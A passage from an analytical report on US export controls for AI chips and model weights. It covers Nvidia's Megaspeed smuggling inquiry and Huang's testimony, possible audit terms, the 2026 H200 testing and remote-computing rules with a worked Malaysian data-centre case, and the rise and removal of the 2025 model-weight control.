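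A company that ships under a valid licence and follows its terms has not broken the licence requirement, even if the sale was unwise. So these figures are better evidence about BIS's licensing policy than about Nvidia's compliance.

One claim could be more serious for Nvidia. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) alleges that some of Nvidia's requests would have relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with the sales. This leaves open whether the companies were fronts, but an auditor would have good reason to check how Nvidia vetted them before naming them in an application.

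### Huang's testimony

House members interviewed Huang under oath for more than 11 hours on December 1. Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had done on the company, or why it had stopped selling to it. A chief executive might not know such details about one customer among many, though Huang had weeks to prepare. Mast called the testimony evidence of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). The phrase resembles the EAR's language about avoiding facts, but it is a politician's opinion of a witness, not a legal finding.

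A committee summary also found that Huang and Teter appeared to contradict each other on several points (Wang, 2026, *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress*). The committees published the full transcript of Huang's interview on December 4.

Jensen Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

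In *Jensen Huang hearing*, Mollman and Feldman (2026) report that Huang admitted to Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He thought this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers. He also acknowledged that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports.

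He did not admit that Nvidia had broken the law. He said he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". Even if that is true, Nvidia could still be liable, because the EAR defines knowledge more broadly than belief.

The same day, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. This counts in Nvidia's favour, because the department leads the criminal investigation of Megaspeed and has probably seen many of the relevant records. But the comment was not a formal decision to close a case, and it does not bind BIS, which can bring civil cases on weaker evidence of intent. The Wall Street Journal reported that the securities regulator has also opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia misled investors.

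### What an auditor would examine at a server maker

According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, 17 defendants have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but the statement does not mention a settlement with a company. Hao Global, a small Texas firm, reportedly pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case over smuggled Nvidia chips. A case against a small trader is a poor guide to what BIS would require of a large company that will keep exporting for years.

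The rest of this section is therefore inference from the earlier orders. If BIS treated a server maker as it treated Applied Materials, it would require two annual internal audits of the company's exports of controlled servers. An auditor who took the task seriously would follow each sale through four stages:

| Stage | What the auditor would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Who ultimately owns the buyer, whether it has enough data-centre space, and who released any hold on its orders | Much of the evidence comes from the buyer |
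| Resale | Limits on resale in contracts, and distributors' records of their own customers | The seller may have a contract only with the first buyer |
| Installation | Whether the servers are at the stated site, switched on, and match the serial numbers sold | Someone may stage the site for a planned visit |
| Later location | Repeat visits, repair requests, and any data the servers send about their location | Customers may refuse, or move the servers between checks |

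The first stage resembles the work in earlier audits. Cadence's main failure, too, was that it did not identify the real customer. A server auditor would also have to trace a buyer's ultimate parent, which can be hard when the owners are private companies in several countries.

The last two stages go further, because the auditor has to look beyond the seller's files and inspect equipment in someone else's building. Cadence's order covers re-exports and transfers as well as exports, so BIS could use similar wording to cover what happens after delivery. But an order binds only the company that signs it, so the server maker's auditor may not be able to inspect a customer's site unless the contract with that customer allows it. BIS could partly solve this by requiring the company to include inspection rights in new contracts.

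Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed a system, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling by verifying where its chips are, but he cautioned that not every customer or country would accept it. BIS could make such a system a condition of an order. An auditor could then compare the reported locations with the sales records, which would be cheaper than visiting every site and harder to defeat with replicas.

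For Nvidia itself, an audit would be weaker at every stage after the first. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang told the Senate that their users were "not my customers" and that knowing who they were was "a real problem". An audit of Nvidia's direct sales could find every one of them lawful even while smugglers bought the finished servers elsewhere. To learn where the chips ended up, BIS would probably need to audit the server makers and cloud providers as well. (Renting chips to a Chinese customer over a network also raises separate legal questions from shipping them.)

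The audit schedules in the earlier orders would be too slow for this trade. Under Applied Materials' schedule, the company reports on each calendar year by the following July. If someone diverted servers in late April, BIS might not learn of it from the audit for 14 months. The alleged Supermicro scheme moved half a billion dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks. Quarterly checks on the largest new customers would make more sense than a yearly review of everything.

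The choice of auditor would also matter more than it did at Cadence. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro insiders found a friendly auditor and controlled what the auditors saw, so hiring an outsider would not be enough. BIS could bring back two terms from ZTE's 2017 order, the veto over auditors and the auditor's duty to report violations. Unannounced visits would also help, if the country's rules allowed them, because staging equipment is easier when the company knows the inspection date.

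BIS might not have enough leverage over Nvidia to obtain terms like these. A suspended denial order deters a company only if the company thinks BIS might activate it. When Nvidia reinstated Huang, its shares rose by about a third and the S&P 500 rose 5%, according to Nolan. Cutting Nvidia off from exports would presumably hurt the market far more than his return helped it, and the White House had already pressed for that return. The threat would be more credible against a server maker such as Supermicro, which is easier to replace. With Nvidia, BIS could more realistically make audits a condition of the licences the company needs for its sales to China.

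## The 2026 rules on chip testing and remote computing

In 2026 BIS issued two rules that impose checks on companies even if they have never broken an export rule. Since January 15, exporters have had a realistic chance of getting licences to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but an independent laboratory in the United States must first test every shipment. Since November 19, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to rent out large amounts of AI computing to Chinese companies. Cloud providers that previously had little to do with export controls could now face the same penalties and audits as companies that ship chips.

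### Conditions for selling the H200 to China

BIS used to presume that it would refuse applications to send these chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits.

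The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a license to ship the same chip to China from a third country. To qualify, chips made in Taiwan would therefore have to pass through the United States first, where an American laboratory could test them.

To get case-by-case review, the applicant must certify that it meets these conditions:

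| Subject | What the applicant must show or confirm |
|---|---|
| Supply | Exports will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them |
| Volume | The computing power of the product sent to China and Macau is at most 50% of what US customers have received |
| Prohibited users | No military, weapons-related or listed party will get the chips or use them remotely |
| Customer checks | The buyer has described how it screens remote users |
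| Remote users | BIS has a list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran |
| AI models | A buyer that rents out the chips will limit who receives models trained on them |
| Security | The buyer's site has physical security, which the applicant describes |
| Testing | A qualified laboratory will review every shipment before export |

The applicant must also report how many units it has shipped to American customers and explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch. BIS applies a presumption of denial to the application if the applicant neither provides the certification nor commits to providing it before export.

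BIS predicted about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate looks far too low for an exporter that has to collect a Chinese cloud company's screening procedures and customer list.

### The laboratory test

BIS was much more specific about the laboratory's independence than it had been about Seagate's outside auditor, whom it described only as "unaffiliated". The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China, Macau or another D:5 country may control it. It cannot have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, and it cannot gain anything from the export except its testing fee.

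The laboratory must confirm that four figures are no higher than the application states:

- total processing performance
- total memory bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other devices
- the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip

The laboratory may test a representative sample of each batch rather than every chip, but it must choose the sample itself. The audit orders lack this useful safeguard.

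If the figures are correct, the laboratory gives the exporter a certificate, and the exporter submits it to BIS before shipping. BIS therefore receives the result through the company, as it could with Seagate's audit report. That is less of a concern here because the certificate covers a few measurable facts and the exporter cannot legally ship without it.

BIS does not approve laboratories in advance, but it can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. An exporter using that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it tells BIS it has chosen another. BIS had no comparable power over Seagate's consultant.

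A chip seller with a clean record must hire an independent tester before it ships anything, while Applied Materials, which paid the maximum fine, audits itself. BIS may see less need for outsiders in audits, but independent testing is also easier to require, because a laboratory can measure a chip's speed without reading the seller's emails or judging whether a customer is honest.

The rule is a good precedent for requiring outside checks when no violation has occurred, but a weaker one for outside audits of a company's conduct. The test can stop an exporter from shipping a faster chip than BIS approved, but it does not show who uses the chip afterward.

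It is also unclear how much testing has taken place. The licence records that House Republicans released in November were marked "Approved, not shipped", so laboratories may have tested few chips so far.

### Who uses the licensed chips

A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s may rent them to hundreds of other companies, so BIS also requires the exporter to obtain and submit a description of the buyer's screening procedures and a list of intended remote users from the eight places. The list includes companies elsewhere if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of the eight.

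BIS did not require an outsider to check any of this, although it did require independent checks of the chip's speed. Who uses the chip is harder to verify than its speed and probably matters more. BIS plans to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but most of the evidence will still come from the buyer, and a buyer that planned to serve a military customer would have a strong reason to leave that customer off the list.

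If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify, through the buyer if necessary, that nobody will pass model weights (the numbers, set by training, that make an AI model work) trained on those chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer from openly publishing a model it had trained on rented H200s unless BIS agreed. The buyer and its cloud customers also may not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

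These conditions are unusual for a hardware licence because they restrict what people do with an AI model after training. They would also be very hard to enforce, because the model's weights can be copied as a file and the exporter has no obvious way of knowing which chips in a Chinese data centre produced them.

### Why renting used to be outside the rules

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014.

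BIS took a similar view of software. A company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without exporting the program, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Cadence's listed customers did download files, so BIS could charge Cadence with exporting them.

In November 2026 BIS narrowed this exemption with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS did not redefine renting as an export. Instead, it now controls the chips according to what the data centre will do with them. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to certain customers. Those are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another D:5 country. (D:5 is the group of countries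 under a US arms embargo.)

The rule can apply even when no chip moves, because the EAR count a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country as a transfer. A data centre can therefore transfer its own chips by giving a Chinese customer access to them.

The new restrictions do not seem to cover data centres inside the United States. BIS describes the restrictions as covering "overseas data centers", and a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported. A Chinese company may therefore still be able to rent the same chips in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under this rule.

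### What counts as significant

BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of TPP, added up across chips. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a customer would reach the threshold with about 760 of them. That is a lot of computing for most businesses, but the leading AI companies train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the threshold also covers projects much smaller than theirs.

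Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. A provider could not avoid the rule by giving a Chinese customer 400 H200s at each of two linked sites.

It is less clear how BIS will count several Chinese customers at one data centre. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering computing for "companies", while Wiley says "an entity". If BIS counts the customers together, a provider with ten small Chinese customers could need a licence even if none rents more than 100 chips. One of these law firms suggests that providers consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

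TPP also measures computing capacity, not how long a customer uses it. A customer that rents 1,000 H200s for a weekend has more TPP than one that rents 500 for a year, though the second could do much more training. Unless BIS takes duration into account, the threshold could apply to a large, short rental but not to a smaller one that lasts much longer.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It does not consider these systems the same kind of security threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to large Chinese internet companies, which use a lot of computing for recommendations.

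According to Morrison Foerster, a company that knows about a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content, even if the American chips are inside a foreign-made server.

### Who needs a licence, and by when

The person who needs the licence depends on when the Chinese customer comes along:

| Situation | Who needs a licence | Timing |
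|---|---|---|
| A seller knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing to these customers | The seller | Before shipping |
| A data centre starts providing it after it has received the chips | The owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer | Before the change |
| A data centre was already providing it when BIS published the rule | The data centre, if it wants to continue | By February 17, 2027 |
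| A seller sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | The seller, unless the US exclusion applies | Since November 19, 2026 |

BIS reviews applications under the remote-access control case by case. For Chinese companies outside China, this is more lenient than the January rule, under which BIS presumes it will deny applications to send them the chips themselves. So a Chinese company in Malaysia may have a better chance of renting a large number of chips than of buying them.

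Existing providers must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days of the rule's effective date. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which could include losing access to new chips. A provider that applies in February could easily miss the deadline while BIS considers its application.

The rule covers data centres outside embargoed countries if they serve customers from those countries. Its 90-day period is for data centres already serving such customers. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period, subject to conditions. Some press coverage has confused these terms. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the restrictions cover data centres in embargoed countries and that companies with pending chip sales have 90 days to get licences.

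### The five countries and American companies

BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of chip diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

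A seller does not need this licence if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but the seller must file reports. These are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for BIS to approve its chip purchases, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait.

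The monthly reports are much faster than the audits in BIS's settlements. But they come from the seller, and there is no sign that anyone independent has to check them. The Supermicro charges suggest that paperwork about where servers have gone can be false.

The exclusion also applies only to the licence requirement for the five countries. An American cloud company still needs a licence to provide significant computing to a Chinese customer from its Malaysian data centre.

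BIS tightened two other parts of the supply chain. Factories that make or package advanced chips must start from the presumption that many of them are controlled AI chips, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise when the chip's designer comes from certain countries. BIS also warned governments that tolerate evasion that they could face import restrictions or tougher export rules. (The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.)

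### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese-owned customer

Suppose an American cloud company has a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, with 5,000 H200 chips. In January 2027, a company registered in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, China, asks to rent 600 of them.

The cloud company must first identify its customer's parent company. BIS requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, so checking a customer's Singaporean address and company number would not be enough.

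The 600 chips amount to about 9.5 million TPP, so if the provider has no other such customers, it doesn't need a licence for this one yet. In April the customer asks for 200 more chips, which would bring the total to about 12.6 million, so the provider needs a licence before it provides them. If customers can add chips automatically, the provider would have to cap this account, because otherwise the customer could cross the threshold without any employee making a decision.

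The answer would be the same if the extra 200 chips were in a linked data centre in Singapore. If the customer used the chips only to recommend products in a shopping app, the exemption would probably apply. But the cloud company may not be able to see what its customers run, and a customer could use the same chips to train a language model overnight. A signed promise would be some evidence, though not much if how the customer used the chips looked like training.

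The company that sold the servers to the data centre has duties too. It has to file the monthly reports, but it needs no licence just to send chips to Malaysia, because the cloud company is American. It does need a licence if it knows that the cloud company plans to give the Chinese customer 800 chips. Sellers will probably start asking cloud companies about their largest customers before each sale.

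To show that it had followed the rule, the cloud company would want to have at least these records:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Ownership documents for each large customer, up to the ultimate parent | Whether the rule covers the customer |
| The names of resellers' own customers | Whether a Chinese company has access indirectly |
| A daily log of each customer's capacity, in TPP, across linked sites | Whether and when the total passed 12 million |
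| The customer's stated use, with supporting evidence | Whether the recommender exemption applies |
| Purchase documents, serial numbers and licences | Which chips the customer used and on what terms |

Resellers could be the hardest part of complying. The rule covers indirect access, and a reseller may refuse to name its customers to a cloud company that could sell to them directly.

### From a missed licence to an audit

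Now suppose the sales team recorded the customer as Singaporean and approved the extra 200 chips in April without a licence. The company finds the mistake in September.

BIS would have to show that the company had "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that the use was highly probable, so payments from a bank in Shenzhen could be enough. If the customer had hidden its parent well, the company would have a decent defence. The knowledge requirement makes the remote-access control harder to break by accident than the rule behind Cadence's download charges, which had no such requirement. But the duty to check ownership helps BIS, because a company that never asked would struggle to plead ignorance.

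The maximum fine is unclear. BIS can impose up to twice the value of the transaction, but the value of a rental could mean the rent or the price of the chips. If the 800 chips cost $25 million and the customer paid $6 million in rent, the maximum would be $50 million based on the chip price or $12 million based on the rent. BIS might well choose the higher figure, because the agreed total in Cadence's case included the market value of hardware that the company had only lent.

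The company could probably reduce the fine a lot by reporting the mistake in September. It might also avoid an audit, as Bosch did. If it didn't report the mistake and BIS found out anyway, it would be in a similar position to Cadence. BIS would send a proposed charging letter, and the company would probably settle. The order could then require two annual internal audits of its exports, re-exports and transfers. Including transfers would be important because the violation in this example involves chips that stayed in the same building.

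An audit like this would be easier than one at a server maker, because a cloud company still has the chips and the logs of who used them. An auditor could list every customer that ever rented more than, say, 500 H200s at once, then trace who owned each customer, which would be most of the work.

BIS would also have a credible threat against most cloud companies. A denial order would cut them off from new chips and make it hard to repair the ones they had, which would be devastating for a mid-sized provider. BIS would be much less likely to issue one against the largest American providers, for the same reasons that it would hesitate to cut off Nvidia.

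BIS may be able to require audits of cloud companies without first finding a violation. A cloud company must now apply for a licence to serve large Chinese customers, and BIS can attach conditions to licences. It could, for example, require an independent firm to check the company's customer list and capacity logs every year, much as it requires a laboratory to test H200s. BIS doesn't appear to have announced such a condition, but imposing one would be a more direct route to outside audits than waiting for a company to break the rules and settle.

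### Objections to the November rule

Companies have until January 19, 2027 to send comments to BIS, so lawyers' early warnings are a better guide than formal industry positions to the likely objections.

The most serious legal objection is to how the rule treats earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about their legal status. BIS could try to bring cases against cloud companies over deals they made before November. Wiley, by contrast, states that export controls did not previously stop data centres from providing such access. A provider that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 would have a strong argument that BIS had given it no fair warning. The argument would be weaker if the chips had reached the data centre illegally.

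Providers will probably also object to the threshold and the definition of linked data centres, both of which Morrison Foerster identifies as key issues for comment. Cloud companies often connect their sites so that one can take over work from another. If BIS interprets "linked" broadly, a company may have to track Chinese customers' use across a whole region, or give up some of the efficiency that makes cloud computing cheap.

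BIS replies that the rule is a "logical extension" of existing controls, since a Chinese company already needs a licence to receive these chips. It argues that large amounts of rented computing can train or run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The threshold and the recommender exemption also show that BIS made some effort to leave ordinary business alone. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, supported the rule as a way to close loopholes, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

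BIS's basic argument is hard to dispute on its own terms. If the government is worried about what Chinese companies can train, it makes little sense to control only who owns a chip, and not who uses it.

However, the rule may be easier to evade than BIS hopes. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected providers and stay below the threshold at all of them. Training one model across them would be slower and more awkward than using a single cluster, but the company could train several smaller models or serve existing ones without much trouble.

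Critics have also objected to how the government made the rule. BIS put it into force before taking comments, which the Export Control Reform Act allows. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This does not make the rule invalid, but companies will need BIS to explain terms such as "linked", and its officials may be less sure what those terms were meant to cover because they did not write them.

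The requirement for the five countries could revive the dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule, which industry and several US allies protested against in 2025. The new requirement is much narrower, but it affects some of the same countries and favours American cloud companies over local ones.

### Legislation and customer identification

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power to control remote access itself. BIS based the November rule on exports and transfers of chips instead, which suggests that it still lacked that power. The act would let BIS regulate rentals directly and give it a stronger response to companies that cite the 2009 opinion.

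In January 2024, the Commerce Department separately proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some large AI training projects to the government. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

The November rule overlaps with a customer-identification rule, because a data centre abroad must know who owns its large customers to comply. But it does not seem to require the same checks for chips in the United States, where a customer-identification rule would have had the most effect.

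## Export controls on model weights

Chip controls make it harder for some companies to train a powerful AI model, but they do little to stop a finished model from leaving the United States. BIS has tried to control the export of model weights directly only once. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required developers to get a licence before exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Some companies could store weights abroad without a licence if they met security conditions, including yearly checks by an outside assessor. BIS never enforced the rule, and it removed the weights control in November 2026. A developer can still break export law by sharing its weights, but mostly if the recipient is a prohibited customer.

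### What the 2025 rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a new entry, 4E091, for model weights on the Commerce Control List. It focused on weights because the rest of a model is easier to reproduce (BIS, 2025). Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, or rivals can work them out, but the weights come from an expensive training run. BIS also worried that anyone who stole the weights could copy them and send them around the world instantly.

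BIS feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and would support powerful cyberattacks. It hoped that slowing the models' spread would give people time to understand the risks of each generation and develop "safety mitigations". The rule was therefore partly about AI safety, unlike the rules that Seagate and Cadence broke.

The control initially applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. About 30,000 Nvidia H200 chips could perform that many operations in roughly three months if they ran at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

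Some models above this threshold were exempt too. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text in a database of AI policies, BIS compared a closed model with the most capable published one. For example, if it would take 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model as good as the best published one, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 needed no licence. The published model could come from any country, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing a better open model. The exemption is reasonable, because there is little point in restricting a model when an equally good one is free to download.

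This test measured computation rather than ability, so a developer that found a much more efficient training method could have exported the best model in the world without needing a licence.

BIS exempted openly published weights. For the remaining closed models, a developer needed a licence to export weights to any country, including close allies, unless an exception applied. The main exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allies and partners. They could receive weights anywhere except China, Macau and other arms-embargoed places, if the facility that stored the weights met the security conditions. BIS's default was to refuse licences for companies headquartered elsewhere. An American developer could have run its model in its own data centre in Brazil, but BIS would probably have stopped it from giving a Brazilian company a copy.

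The rule also covered weights trained abroad on controlled chips. Fine-tuning or compressing a model abroad did not exempt it from the rule.

### The security conditions

To use the exception, a company had to store the weights in a facility that met standards close to the US government's strictest ones for unclassified cloud services. Among other things:

- An accredited outside assessor had to attest each year that the facility complied, and BIS could see the attestation.
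- The weights had to be on devices that no other organisation used.
- The company had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface connected to the weights.
- People who had worked for the Chinese government or military, or for an organisation on the Entity List, could not have unescorted access to the data centre.

The data limit was meant to slow theft of the weights. The company had to work out how much output each interface needed, then cap it at that rate. If an attacker could still extract the weights through the interface within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface that it had secured against extraction. For one terabyte of weights, the six-month threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. A popular chatbot sends far more text than that across all its users.

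The yearly attestation was the closest BIS has come to requiring outside audits of AI developers. Its requirements for the assessor were also stricter than those for the outside consultant in Seagate's order. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, and to have already certified a provider at FedRAMP's highest level.

But these conditions applied only to weights stored abroad. The rule set no comparable standard for weights that developers kept in the United States, even though those could also be stolen.

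### How the control ended

BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions. On May 13, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

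BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would hold back American innovation, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. These complaints seem to have been mainly about its limits on chips. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) mentions opposition from Nvidia, which sells chips. The new guidance BIS announced with the decision was also about chips.

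The announcement did not repeal the rule. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review that may have been meant to repeal it, but withdrew the submission two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, was later asked whether the announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress. In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that it was, and noted that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

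For about 18 months, a developer that exported controlled weights without a licence was technically breaking a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. BIS is very unlikely to bring a case over such an export, because the developer could point to the announcement and BIS wrote in November 2026 that the rule "has never been enforced". During the pause, chip exporters were still subject to an older licence requirement that they could overlook, but developers had no such requirement.

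The November 2026 rule on remote computing removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS had promised in 2025 to replace the Diffusion Rule, but the November rule adds new controls only on chips and creates no new category for weights. The closest thing to a newer control on weights is in the January 2026 conditions for selling chips to China, which limit who may receive models trained on those chips. BIS wrote those conditions for Chinese buyers and their cloud customers, not for American developers.

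China may soon control exports of model weights too. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public but offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. This suggests that a Chinese developer might need some kind of permission before releasing a new open model, which the American rule did not require.

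### What still applies to a developer

The EAR still covers a closed model's weights after the category's removal, because the regulations cover nearly every item in the United States and the weights are unpublished technology. Without their own entry, the weights of a general-purpose model are probably EAR99, so a developer can send them to most customers in most countries without a licence.

A developer needs a licence to give its weights to most organisations on the Entity List, just as Cadence needed one to send EAR99 software to a Chinese military university. If the suspended controls on listed companies' affiliates return in January 2027, developers will also have to check who owns their customers. Embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea also apply to EAR99 items.

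BIS also controls certain uses. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a customer will use an item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military intelligence in China. Some of these rules apply to Americans who help with such uses without exporting anything, because the Export Control Reform Act also covers what GAO calls "certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons". If engineers at an AI company knowingly customised a model for a Chinese military intelligence agency, they might still be breaking the law even if the weights stayed in California.

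### Letters to named companies

The regulations also allow BIS to impose a new requirement on one company by sending it a letter saying that a particular export needs a licence. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. The company must then stop those exports until it has a licence.

BIS can tell a company that it needs an export licence without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. It did so in its September 2020 letter to Applied Materials about SMIC. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it up to $5.5 billion.

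BIS could probably send an AI developer a letter requiring a licence to export its model weights. It would have to connect the requirement to a danger that the regulations already cover, such as diversion to Chinese military intelligence, but that would not be difficult if the model were very capable. If the developer then applied for a licence, BIS could make yearly security audits a condition of approval.

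Sending a company a letter would be much faster than creating a new category, but less fair, because the letter would bind only that company, and a competitor with an equally capable model could keep exporting. BIS does not normally publish its letters, so outsiders might learn about one only if the company disclosed it.

### Chip designs inside AI companies

A developer may hold technology that BIS controls more tightly than the model. Google and OpenAI, for example, design their own AI chips. Entry 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing advanced chips, so unpublished design files could need a licence even when the weights do not.

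The entry covers information for designing or making chips, so it does not cover instructions for running a model efficiently on an Nvidia processor. An auditor at an AI developer would need to identify which teams have chip design information, including any that suppliers shared in confidence, and who can access it.

The rules on deemed exports matter most here. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, BIS treats that as an export to China, even though the technology has not left the country. An engineer with a green card does not count as a foreign person. BIS exempts deemed exports from some of its chip controls, so the company would have to check which entry on the control list covers the technology, as well as the engineer's nationality.

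### Four ways to share or lose weights

The table assumes a closed model above the 2025 threshold, with no prohibited customer or use.

| Event | Would the developer have exported the weights? | Licence under the 2025 rule | Licence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sends weights to a foreign data centre | Yes | Yes, unless an exception applied | Usually no |
| It gives a foreign employee in the United States access to the weights | Yes, as a deemed export | No for most permanent staff | Usually no |
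| It serves the model through an interface | No | No | No |
| An intruder steals the weights | Probably not | Not applicable | Not applicable |

**Sending weights abroad** is the clearest export of the four. It counts even if the developer sends the weights to its own subsidiary and no customer sees them. Today the main risk is the recipient. A developer could be liable if it rents space from a local provider that is on the Entity List and can obtain the weights.

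BIS does not count sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if the technology is protected by strong end-to-end encryption and the company does not intentionally store it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. This is more useful for backing up model weights than for running a model abroad, because a data centre ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

The deemed-export rules can require a licence to give a foreign employee access to controlled technology, and BIS classed model weights as technology. The 2025 rule would have caused serious problems for AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers, but BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries. Companies could still have needed a licence for a visiting student or short-term contractor.

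Without a specific export-control category for model weights, giving an employee from China access to them rarely requires a license. But if the employee takes a copy home to China, that is an ordinary export. The developer could also be responsible if it knew what the employee planned to do with the copy and let it happen.

**Serving the model through an interface.** BIS has long held that using hosted software remotely is not an export. That view should cover a chatbot, because users receive the model's answers and not its weights. The Diffusion Rule also did not restrict access through interfaces, because BIS wanted people around the world to keep using American models while the weights stayed in secure locations.

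A model's answers could still be a problem, though. If a model gave a foreign user unpublished technology for designing an advanced chip, perhaps because another customer had uploaded it, the developer might have exported that technology. BIS would have difficulty treating an answer pieced together from public sources the same way. A developer that did not intend the release would also have a decent case for leniency, but not a complete defence.

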